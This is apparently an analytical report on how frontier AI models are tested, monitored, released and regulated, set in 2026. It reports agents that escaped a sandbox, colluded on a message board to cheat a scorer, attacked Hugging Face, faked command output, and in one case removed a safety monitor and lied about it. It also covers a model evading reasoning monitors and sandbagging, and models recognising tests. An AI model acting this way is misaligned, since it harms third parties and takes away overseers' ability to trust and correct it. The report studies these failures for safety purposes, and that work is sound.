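| Chance that the tests expose a misaligned model | Chance that a model is misaligned after passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

In the last row, passing the tests hardly changes anything. The developer would learn little more from running ten times as many tests of the same kind, because a model that recognises one of them will probably recognise the rest.

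The developer usually doesn't know which row applies. Researchers can test whether investigators would find out by giving them a model that was misaligned on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's parameters or training data, did not. This is encouraging for developers, who have that access, but four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate. A goal deliberately trained into a model may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

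### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. These agents were supposed to work separately, without open internet access.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, found in about 1,300 of the agents' records. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

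OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. One of OpenAI’s teams had already seen an agent using a message board in late May, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that this general kind of cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the attacking.

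The test made things worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to take part.

The incident is strong evidence that a capable model can do serious harm that nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence that models hide their intentions from people. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, and both investigations found few attempts to deceive humans. In more than 7 percent of the records, agents had faked the output of a command, but the fakes the investigators saw were trials that anyone could easily spot. A monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have had plenty to report, but OpenAI didn't have one running.

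Other companies have had similar trouble, so the problem isn't limited to one model or one company's training. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its hacking tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Neither count can be turned into a rate, because the number of tasks the agents attempted isn't given.

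### Do models know when they are in a test?

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by giving models a mix of test and real conversations and asking which were which. Given a random test conversation and a random real one, the best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent. Raman and colleagues' tentative limit of 60 percent is based on a slightly different measure, but 83 percent is so far above it that the difference matters little.

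A more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, identified its situation as a possible test so often that Apollo Research declined to treat the model's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

The second step of the argument is right that developers learn less from a test when the model recognises it, but the results can make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If Astra attacked the simulated targets in AISI's exercise because it thought nothing was real, the exercise made it look more dangerous than it is.

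Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. OpenAI's replay of employees' coding tasks is harder to recognise as a test than an invented puzzle, because the tasks were real. But everyday work rarely gives a model the chance to cause a disaster. To see what a model would do with such a chance, testers have to invent a convincing one.

### When a model can keep things out of its reasoning

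Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers run monitors that read it. OpenAI used this method to reconstruct what its agents had been trying to get from Hugging Face. Such monitors work only if the written reasoning includes the steps that matter.

OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and takes this to mean that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model that needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem still has to leave some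 trace.

OpenAI mostly tested whether Astra could evade monitors when instructed to, which provides little evidence about whether it would do so unprompted. Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol on other tests, which is reassuring. But if a model can hide its reasoning, its developer can no longer argue that monitoring would reveal any bad intentions. The developer has to argue that the model has none, which is what the monitor was supposed to check.

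Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to expect that the current monitors, which read a model's reasoning, will become inadequate. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he gives a successor to these monitors as an example of a milestone that developers should reach before they pass a shared limit.

### The model that failed its tests

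OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope, which is what its users had allowed it to do. OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

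Optimists and pessimists can both cite this case. The tests exposed a problem before the model reached the public, and the company acted on the result despite heavy commercial pressure. But a model that skilfully hid its misbehaviour would have passed, and GPT-6 Astra's better scores did not guarantee that the same company's next version, only weeks later, would do as well.

The case also shows that a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. When a model oversteps in a test, the developer learns that it can happen, unless the model did so only because it recognised that the situation wasn't real. When a later version passes, either the developer has fixed the problem or the model has become better at recognising the test. Retraining can have either effect, and developers can't easily tell which it had if they retrain a model against the same tests they use to judge it.

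New abilities make it even harder to apply conclusions about one model to the next, because testers can only write tests for abilities they have thought of. OpenAI tracks progress by log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's models started solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

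### Can a weaker system supervise a stronger one?

People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so developers already use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If models become more capable than people, a weaker overseer will have to supervise a stronger system. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well this might work.

They treated oversight as a contest in which the stronger system tries to get away with something and the overseer tries to stop it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The weaker player's expected score is:

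1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With a gap of 400 points, the weaker side's chance of winning is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. But a 400-point gap in general ability doesn't have to mean a 400-point gap at oversight, because being smarter helps more in some contests than in others. The researchers therefore had models of different strengths play four games. In one, an overseer looks for a weakness deliberately planted in a program.

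They also considered supervision in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of ten stages worked 90 percent of the time, all ten would work only about 35 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game. With a general gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, oversight succeeded this often:

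| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden liars | 13.5% |
| Finding a planted weakness in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

No safety engineer would accept a safeguard that fails at least about half the time. But these rates apply when the stronger system is trying to beat its overseer, which a well-aligned system wouldn't do. They therefore show how much protection oversight gives if alignment has already failed. Real overseers also have advantages that the games leave out, such as being able to examine a model's internal activity or shut it down after a single suspicious act.

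Later results on monitoring are more encouraging. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on agents that were secretly doing something harmful, such as leaking private information. Weaker models could reliably monitor stronger agents if the researchers gave them a good way to work through the long record of an agent's actions. Passing suspicious cases to people also helped. But monitors became much less reliable when the agent knew it was being monitored, and an agent in public use can read about its monitors online.

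The Hugging Face investigation is an example from outside the laboratory. METR analysed the agents' records with the help of AI models similar to the ones involved in the incident. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents hadn't written their reasoning to fool an investigator. METR's staff noticed the problem because they checked, but they had 1,300 records, and a company may have millions.

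### Is control impossible in principle?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further than the employees who spoke to Axios. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that people can't fully control an AI system more intelligent than they are, however good their engineering becomes.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. An aligned car works out that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest area. A car with delegated control decides for itself what is good for the passenger, and might drive to the gym. In his view, none of these gives people both safety and control, because a car that obeys literally is dangerous and one that uses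 its own judgment takes some of the decision away from the passenger.

He also argues that explicit control is paradoxical, because a system ordered to disobey can't follow the order without breaking it. This is correct, but it only proves that no system can obey every possible order. The same limit applies to kettles, which people make acceptably safe.

The trade-off in the car example is more serious. Nearly everyone would accept a car overruling its passenger for a few seconds while it waits for a safe place to stop. It is harder to say whether people would accept the same from a system that understands far more than they do, because they couldn't check whether its reasons were good. But Yampolskiy's conclusion is about complete control, while an acceptance criterion only requires a public product to keep its residual risk below a limit. His argument is also about systems beyond human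 intelligence in general, and Mills reports that the companies' internal models have not reached that level.

Some impossibility claims rest on a theorem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. Suppose a checker could correctly tell whether any given program will do harm. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, does nothing if the checker predicts harm, and does harm if the checker predicts none. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

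But a developer who wants to release a product needs to judge only that product, not every possible program. An engineer can prove that the hypothetical system that only labels pictures as "hot dog" or "not hot dog" will never send an email, because nothing in it can send one. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Neither proof conflicts with Turing's theorem.

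The theorem also allows a cautious checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A regulator could permit only the programs that such a checker had proved safe. The regulator would then reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one.

To prove that a frontier model does no harm, somebody would have to define harm mathematically, including harm done by persuading a person or by running code on somebody else's computer, and then trace the model's behaviour through an enormous number of parameters that no person wrote. Nobody knows how to do either for a general-purpose model. Proofs about the software around the model are more realistic. For example, an engineer might prove that a payment program never transfers money without a person's approval, whatever the model outputs.

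### Better alignment and better engineering

Developers can answer the pessimists by pointing out that Astra did much better than Sol, both on the replayed coding tasks and in OpenAI's test with planted answers. A trend of improvement would matter more than any single score, but GPT-6.1 Astra did not continue it.

AI may also speed up the repairs. Anthropic reported in an August 2026 study that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research tasks themselves, had mitigated ten target failures. If such systems get better at alignment research as quickly as models gain dangerous abilities, safety could keep up. However, they can only target failures that someone has identified, and the argument about weakening evidence mostly concerns failures nobody has seen. Developers also have to trust the automated researchers, which brings back the question of who supervises them.

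Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who are sceptical of predictions that technology will bring catastrophe, give a different answer. They blame the Hugging Face incident on training that rewarded cheating, impossible tasks, virtually unlimited computing budgets and a badly secured test environment. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. The writers say they have no special expertise in AI, but some engineers agree with them. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon, told SC Media (*Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*) that the incident was "less about models 'going rogue'" than about the infrastructure and controls around them.

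OpenAI's experiments support them. After the incident, the company measured how often a model tried to compromise outside infrastructure during the same hacking test. With the instructions and software that its commercial products use, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary and come from a company with an interest in them. But a reduction that large is hard to dismiss, and the results concern the safeguards that customers get.

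Misuse and misalignment are different problems, and a developer needs different safeguards for each. A model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon is being misused, while one that hacks a website when nobody asked it to is misaligned. That people use "misalignment" for both is one of the critics' less convincing arguments for calling the idea incoherent. Neither problem requires a model to be conscious or to have a will of its own, since an agent that has merely learned that hacking earns rewards can do the same damage as one that wants something.

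Poor engineering is also a less reassuring explanation than it sounds. OpenAI fixes most of the shortcuts it finds in its training tasks, but some still get through, and it expects more difficulty as the tasks become more complex. If a few undetected shortcuts can teach a model to attack other companies, then safety depends on engineers catching nearly all of them while competing to release the next model. There is also some evidence that released models misbehave. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent running GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

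A Breakthrough Journal article compares tests of frontier models to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out how it fails. Aircraft makers learn a great deal this way, partly because a wing bends the same amount whether or not anyone is measuring it. Developers can't assume that a model that recognises tests will behave the same way outside them, so the comparison works best for the parts of a product that don't depend on the model's behaviour.

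Brandwine would put the security boundaries outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't override them. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, however badly its training went. These boundaries have to be sound. OpenAI's agents got out through flaws in the software around them. Every boundary also limits what an agent can do for people, who want agents that can read their email, run code and spend money.

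## Does limiting access make a system safe enough?

A developer that can't make a model safe enough for everyone can still restrict who uses it. This lowers the risk of misuse because fewer attackers can reach the model. It does less to reduce the risk from misalignment, because a misaligned agent can cause harm even when its user is trustworthy.

### Five ways to release a model

| Who can use the model | Which risks fall | Which risks remain |
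|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Misuse by outsiders | Theft of the model, misuse by staff, harmful action by the model itself |
| Named partner organisations | Misuse by the general public | Theft, harmful action by the model, misuse by a partner's staff |
| Vetted users who apply | Misuse by people who fail the checks | Attackers who pass the checks or take over a vetted account |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | Misuse that filters and monitoring catch | Jailbreaks, fake accounts, accidents among millions of users |
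| Anyone, with the model's weights | Dependence on one company | Anything people can do with the model after removing its safeguards |

Companies can combine these options, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later pair with the same arrangement. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports discussion of another option, offering the most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. A program that accepts mathematical problems and returns only proofs would be of very little use to a criminal.

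Vetting and safeguards can reinforce each other. In the worked example in the section on risk thresholds, 200 determined attackers a year targeted the model, and the safeguards could fail against at most 1 in 40,000 attackers. If vetting kept out 99 percent of the attackers, two a year would reach the model, and the safeguards could fail against up to 1 in 400 under the same risk limit.

But vetted users often get a model with fewer filters, because the filters interrupt their work. With no filters, the vetting alone would have to keep out all but 1 in 40,000 attackers, and it seems unlikely that any background check could do that.

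### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce convincing fake news. From May, OpenAI published increasingly large versions, which it called staged release, and after six months its policy team reported on the effects. It published the full model in November. According to The Decoder, the feared harms had not materialised, probably in part because alternatives had become available.

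Some researchers considered the delay a wise precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release might set a useful precedent but achieved little because other people could easily replicate the work. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University had already done so in August 2019, training their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing.

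OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of GPT-2, since no flood of fake news followed the full model's release. Had OpenAI never published it, the absence of harm would have shown very little, because the restriction might have prevented the harm. Critics who cite GPT-2 against every later warning are overgeneralizing from one weak model. The staged release also delayed the full model by only nine months, and OpenAI could have stopped at any stage if it had seen serious misuse.

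Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that after GPT-2, no major developer withheld a system as too dangerous for the public until Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. Jack Clark, who had handled communications about GPT-2 at OpenAI, had by then co-founded Anthropic.

This time the company could cite specific findings. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

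### Vetted access for defenders

Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which also had eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It planned a separate Cyber Verification Program for individual security professionals whose work its filters would interrupt.

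Mythos 5 followed in June under similar terms. Microsoft's *Claude Mythos 5*, a product page, describes the approved users as "a small vetted group of partners". According to the page, early testers found 20 to 30 percent more flaws in the same code than they had with Mythos Preview. This is a sales claim, but if it's roughly right, vetted access gives defenders a real benefit.

OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can qualify by verifying their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI has since added Daybreak, which gives vetted defenders and researchers stronger abilities for cyber defence, and Rosalind, a life sciences model with similar restrictions.

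An identity check establishes who somebody is, but not what they will do later or who else might get their password. OpenAI therefore also investigates activity after it happens. AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in hacking, biological weapons or attempts to copy a model, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. Unlike a filter that checks one conversation at a time, they can combine information from several accounts.

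There is little public evidence on how well vetting works. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and all of the cases involved models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines, which are open to the public. None involved Mythos, whose users were vetted. One would expect this if vetting worked, but one would also expect fewer cases without vetting, because Mythos had far fewer users. Anthropic also published only a selection of the misuse it had noticed, so the report may omit cases involving Mythos.

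Limited access can tempt a company to relax its other safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such failure, in which Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations between its contractors and its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the company knows them better, but if only one in ten million of those conversations had been malicious (an invented rate), there would have been about 13.

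Vetting users also can't ensure that the model itself acts safely. Anthropic warned its Glasswing partners not to let Mythos Preview work unsupervised where it could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

Early access helps only if someone fixes the flaws it reveals. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote that he was spending hours a day on AI-generated vulnerability reports. A bank can hire more engineers to handle these reports, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

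### Keeping a model inside the company

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. This would prevent nearly all public misuse. But Anthropic says that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and its unreleased Model 2 helps explain why.

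According to Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, staff used Model 2 for programming, agentic work and generating data. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. In its report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. Axios reported that Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

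A model that works on its own successor can do damage even if it is never released to the public. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how such a model could quietly falsify experiments or steer researchers towards dead ends. Researchers also often work with versions that do not refuse harmful requests, and an employee could use one for an attack or give its weights to a foreign government. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares accidents during internal use to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

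OpenAI had such an accident before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff were trying out a model designed to work on hard problems for long periods. OpenAI had told the model to keep some test results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its safeguards and then restored access.

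The case supports using a model internally before release, because a small group found the problem before the public could. It is weak evidence that a dangerous model can safely stay in internal use indefinitely.

### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI explained how it protects a model during research, internal use and public release. It relies on four layers of protection: the model's alignment, limits on what the model can reach, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a human response.

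OpenAI doesn't trust a model's alignment during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI treats research as especially risky because the models haven't finished safety training and take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Researchers also sometimes run very large groups of agents, such as the 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

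These controls were tested in a real incident on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI agent in training used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

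OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure doesn't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do, and the software can send thousands of messages a minute in the meantime. The system therefore also stops work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

The second stage starts when employees use the model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitorability and adds the same filters against hacking and biological weapons that the public product has. It also generally requires employees who use its programming tool, Codex, to let a second system review risky actions.

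At this stage, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment because isolation would make the model useless for ordinary work, but alignment is the safeguard that developers find hardest to verify. A company that withholds a model from the public but connects it to its own code and messages still accepts much of the misalignment risk that withholding was supposed to avoid.

OpenAI can also restrict its own use of a model. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. At the time, almost four weeks before the release, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in hacking.

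### Models that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights, the opposite of internal use, lets people study the model, adapt it and run it on private data without sending anything to the developer. They can also remove its refusals through further training, and the developer can't monitor them, ban them or withdraw the model. Testing the model with its safeguards on is therefore a poor measure of the residual risk.

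Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model further on tasks related to biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking puzzles.

OpenAI wanted to know whether this altered model reached its High threshold, and whether publishing it would substantially advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model below the High threshold. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

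This test was unusually close to an acceptance criterion, because a reader can tell which result would have counted against release. It also covered the version that a capable attacker would build. But High is a capability threshold, so passing the test doesn't give a probability of harm. The comparison with existing open-weight models also allows a series of small increases, and attackers can keep improving their methods for years after the test, while the published weights stay available.

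The test is useful mainly for weaker models. Astra, which OpenAI rates High in biology and Critical in hacking, would fail it even without modification.

### How long does withholding help?

Withholding a model prevents little misuse once an open-weight model can do the same things. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also from 2025, put the gap at four to eight months. The gap may have changed since. Anthropic estimated that rivals would match its Mythos Preview within six to 18 months, but that estimate also covered closed models.

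If a gap of three to eight months applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between July and December 2026. The gap for hacking could be longer or shorter than these averages, because a model can do well on general benchmarks and still be bad at writing exploits. A malicious group also needs enough computing power to run the model, which may delay the group further.

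Withholding a model may itself lengthen the time before other developers match it. They can copy some of a public model's abilities by training on its answers, but they need access to do so. This benefit shrinks as more partners get access and disappears if somebody steals the weights.

A delay of a few months helps people who fix software flaws much more than people who prepare for a new pathogen. A company that withholds a model because it could help someone make biological weapons therefore has to hope that nobody else releases a comparable one for years.

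### Who gets the power?

Critics object that restricted access concentrates power and knowledge in a few companies. Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's richest companies, which could search their software for flaws with a tool that most smaller companies couldn't buy. The developers have an even greater advantage because they can use an unreleased model to build the next one. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic continued development internally while its rivals slowed down, it would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

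Anthropic initially hid from users that Fable 5 limited its help with AI research. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic later made the limit visible, but Fable 5 still refused such requests or passed them to a weaker model. The limit may have good safety reasons, but it also protects Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

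Secrecy makes the problem worse. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that laboratories that develop models in secret expose the public to risks without its knowledge or consent. California requires the largest developers to report to the state on the risks of internal use, but Transformer points out that the reports are private and don't have to meet any minimum standard.

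Defenders of restricted access can reply that publishing the weights would not distribute power evenly either. Few people could afford to run 10,000 agents on a problem, so the largest companies and governments would still gain the most, while a criminal might need only one agent to cause serious harm. Developers can also share a model's benefits without sharing the model. For example, Daily Sabah reports that a mathematician at Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with help from a Claude model that the public can't use. Other mathematicians can check the proof without access to that model, but Anthropic still decides which problems the model works on.

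Temporary restrictions are easier to defend than permanent ones. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, for example, the public waited only nine weeks for Fable 5. Withholding is harder to defend when a company gives no date or condition for ending it, as with Model 2, although Anthropic says it never intended to sell that model.

Independent scrutiny could also limit the power that secrecy gives a company. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Its chief executive had promised in September that such evaluators would have "employee-like access". Researchers interviewed in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the arrangement is much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the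 organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. For now, the assessors can check much of what OpenAI chooses to show them but would struggle to discover anything it left out.

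## Who should decide what is safe enough?

In most countries, the company that builds a frontier model also decides how much risk is acceptable. The company earns the revenue from releasing the model, but much of the possible harm would fall on people who have never used it.

Suppose releasing an AI system would earn a company $2 billion a year but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage (all invented figures). The expected damage is $5 billion a year, more than twice what the company would earn. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500 million a year. The release would look profitable to the company even if courts made it pay until it was bankrupt. The example leaves out the benefits to users, which might justify the release, but the company has no particular reason to weigh them honestly against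 the expected damage.

Executives care about more than profit, and caution doesn't always upset investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 9 percent the day it announced its training delay, according to CNBC figures that Gupta cites in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. One day's rise is weak evidence, though, and a company that kept delaying would probably lose customers to its rivals.

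### Developers, regulators or the public?

The best argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they know the most about their models and can act fastest. A developer can retrain a filter in days, while a legislature may need years to pass a law. Outsiders often can't check the facts. For example, OpenAI used its own internal code to calculate the scores it published for its models' text prediction, and InfoCom reports that nobody else can verify them.

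The main objection to letting AI companies decide is their conflict of interest. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug companies aren't the only judges of their own products' safety, and they see less and less reason to make an exception for AI. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Expertise also settles only part of the question. An engineer may be the best person to estimate the chance of a disaster, but that gives the engineer no special authority over how much danger other people should have to live with.

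Regulators are accountable in ways companies are not, since courts can overturn their decisions and elected politicians can replace them. They can also apply one limit to every developer, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator then becomes a single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expects rules for companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from competitors.

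Both worries are reasonable, but they also apply to aviation and medicine, where governments have published criteria and granted rights of appeal rather than leaving safety to manufacturers. A regulator should not use such a power the way the US government did in its order against Fable 5, which gave Anthropic no details of the danger.

The public has the strongest claim to decide how much risk is acceptable because it bears the risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to agree. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. But nobody can ask everyone. Even a well-run vote would let a majority accept a risk on behalf of a minority, and most of the people exposed to an American model can't vote in American elections.

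UN Secretary-General António Guterres has said that AI is causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a few companies and individuals. Business Standard adds that many governments depend on those companies for information about what AI systems can do.

These claims conflict less than they appear to, because deciding what is safe enough involves several tasks that different bodies can do. Elected representatives could set the tolerable risk, a regulator could check whether a model meets it, and the developer could supply the evidence. Britain did something like this at Canvey Island, where ministers judged the danger after Parliament had discussed technical reports on it. The arrangement works only if the politicians commit to a definite level of risk. AIGI (2025), a research group on AI governance at Oxford, says a benefit of defining "unacceptable"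 risk is that it forces people to decide how much they will accept.

### What the EU asks developers to promise

The European Union has gone further than most governments in requiring developers to make that decision explicit. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

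Commitment 4 of that chapter requires a developer to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The developer must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why this approach is safe. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or somebody gets around its safeguards. It may proceed only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

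The Future of Life Institute summarises this as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". However, the Code requires only that developers define their tiers by what a model can do, and it makes risk estimates optional. Developers also choose the tiers themselves. A company can therefore meet much of Commitment 4 with the kind of capability threshold it already uses, if it can measure the threshold and explain the choice.

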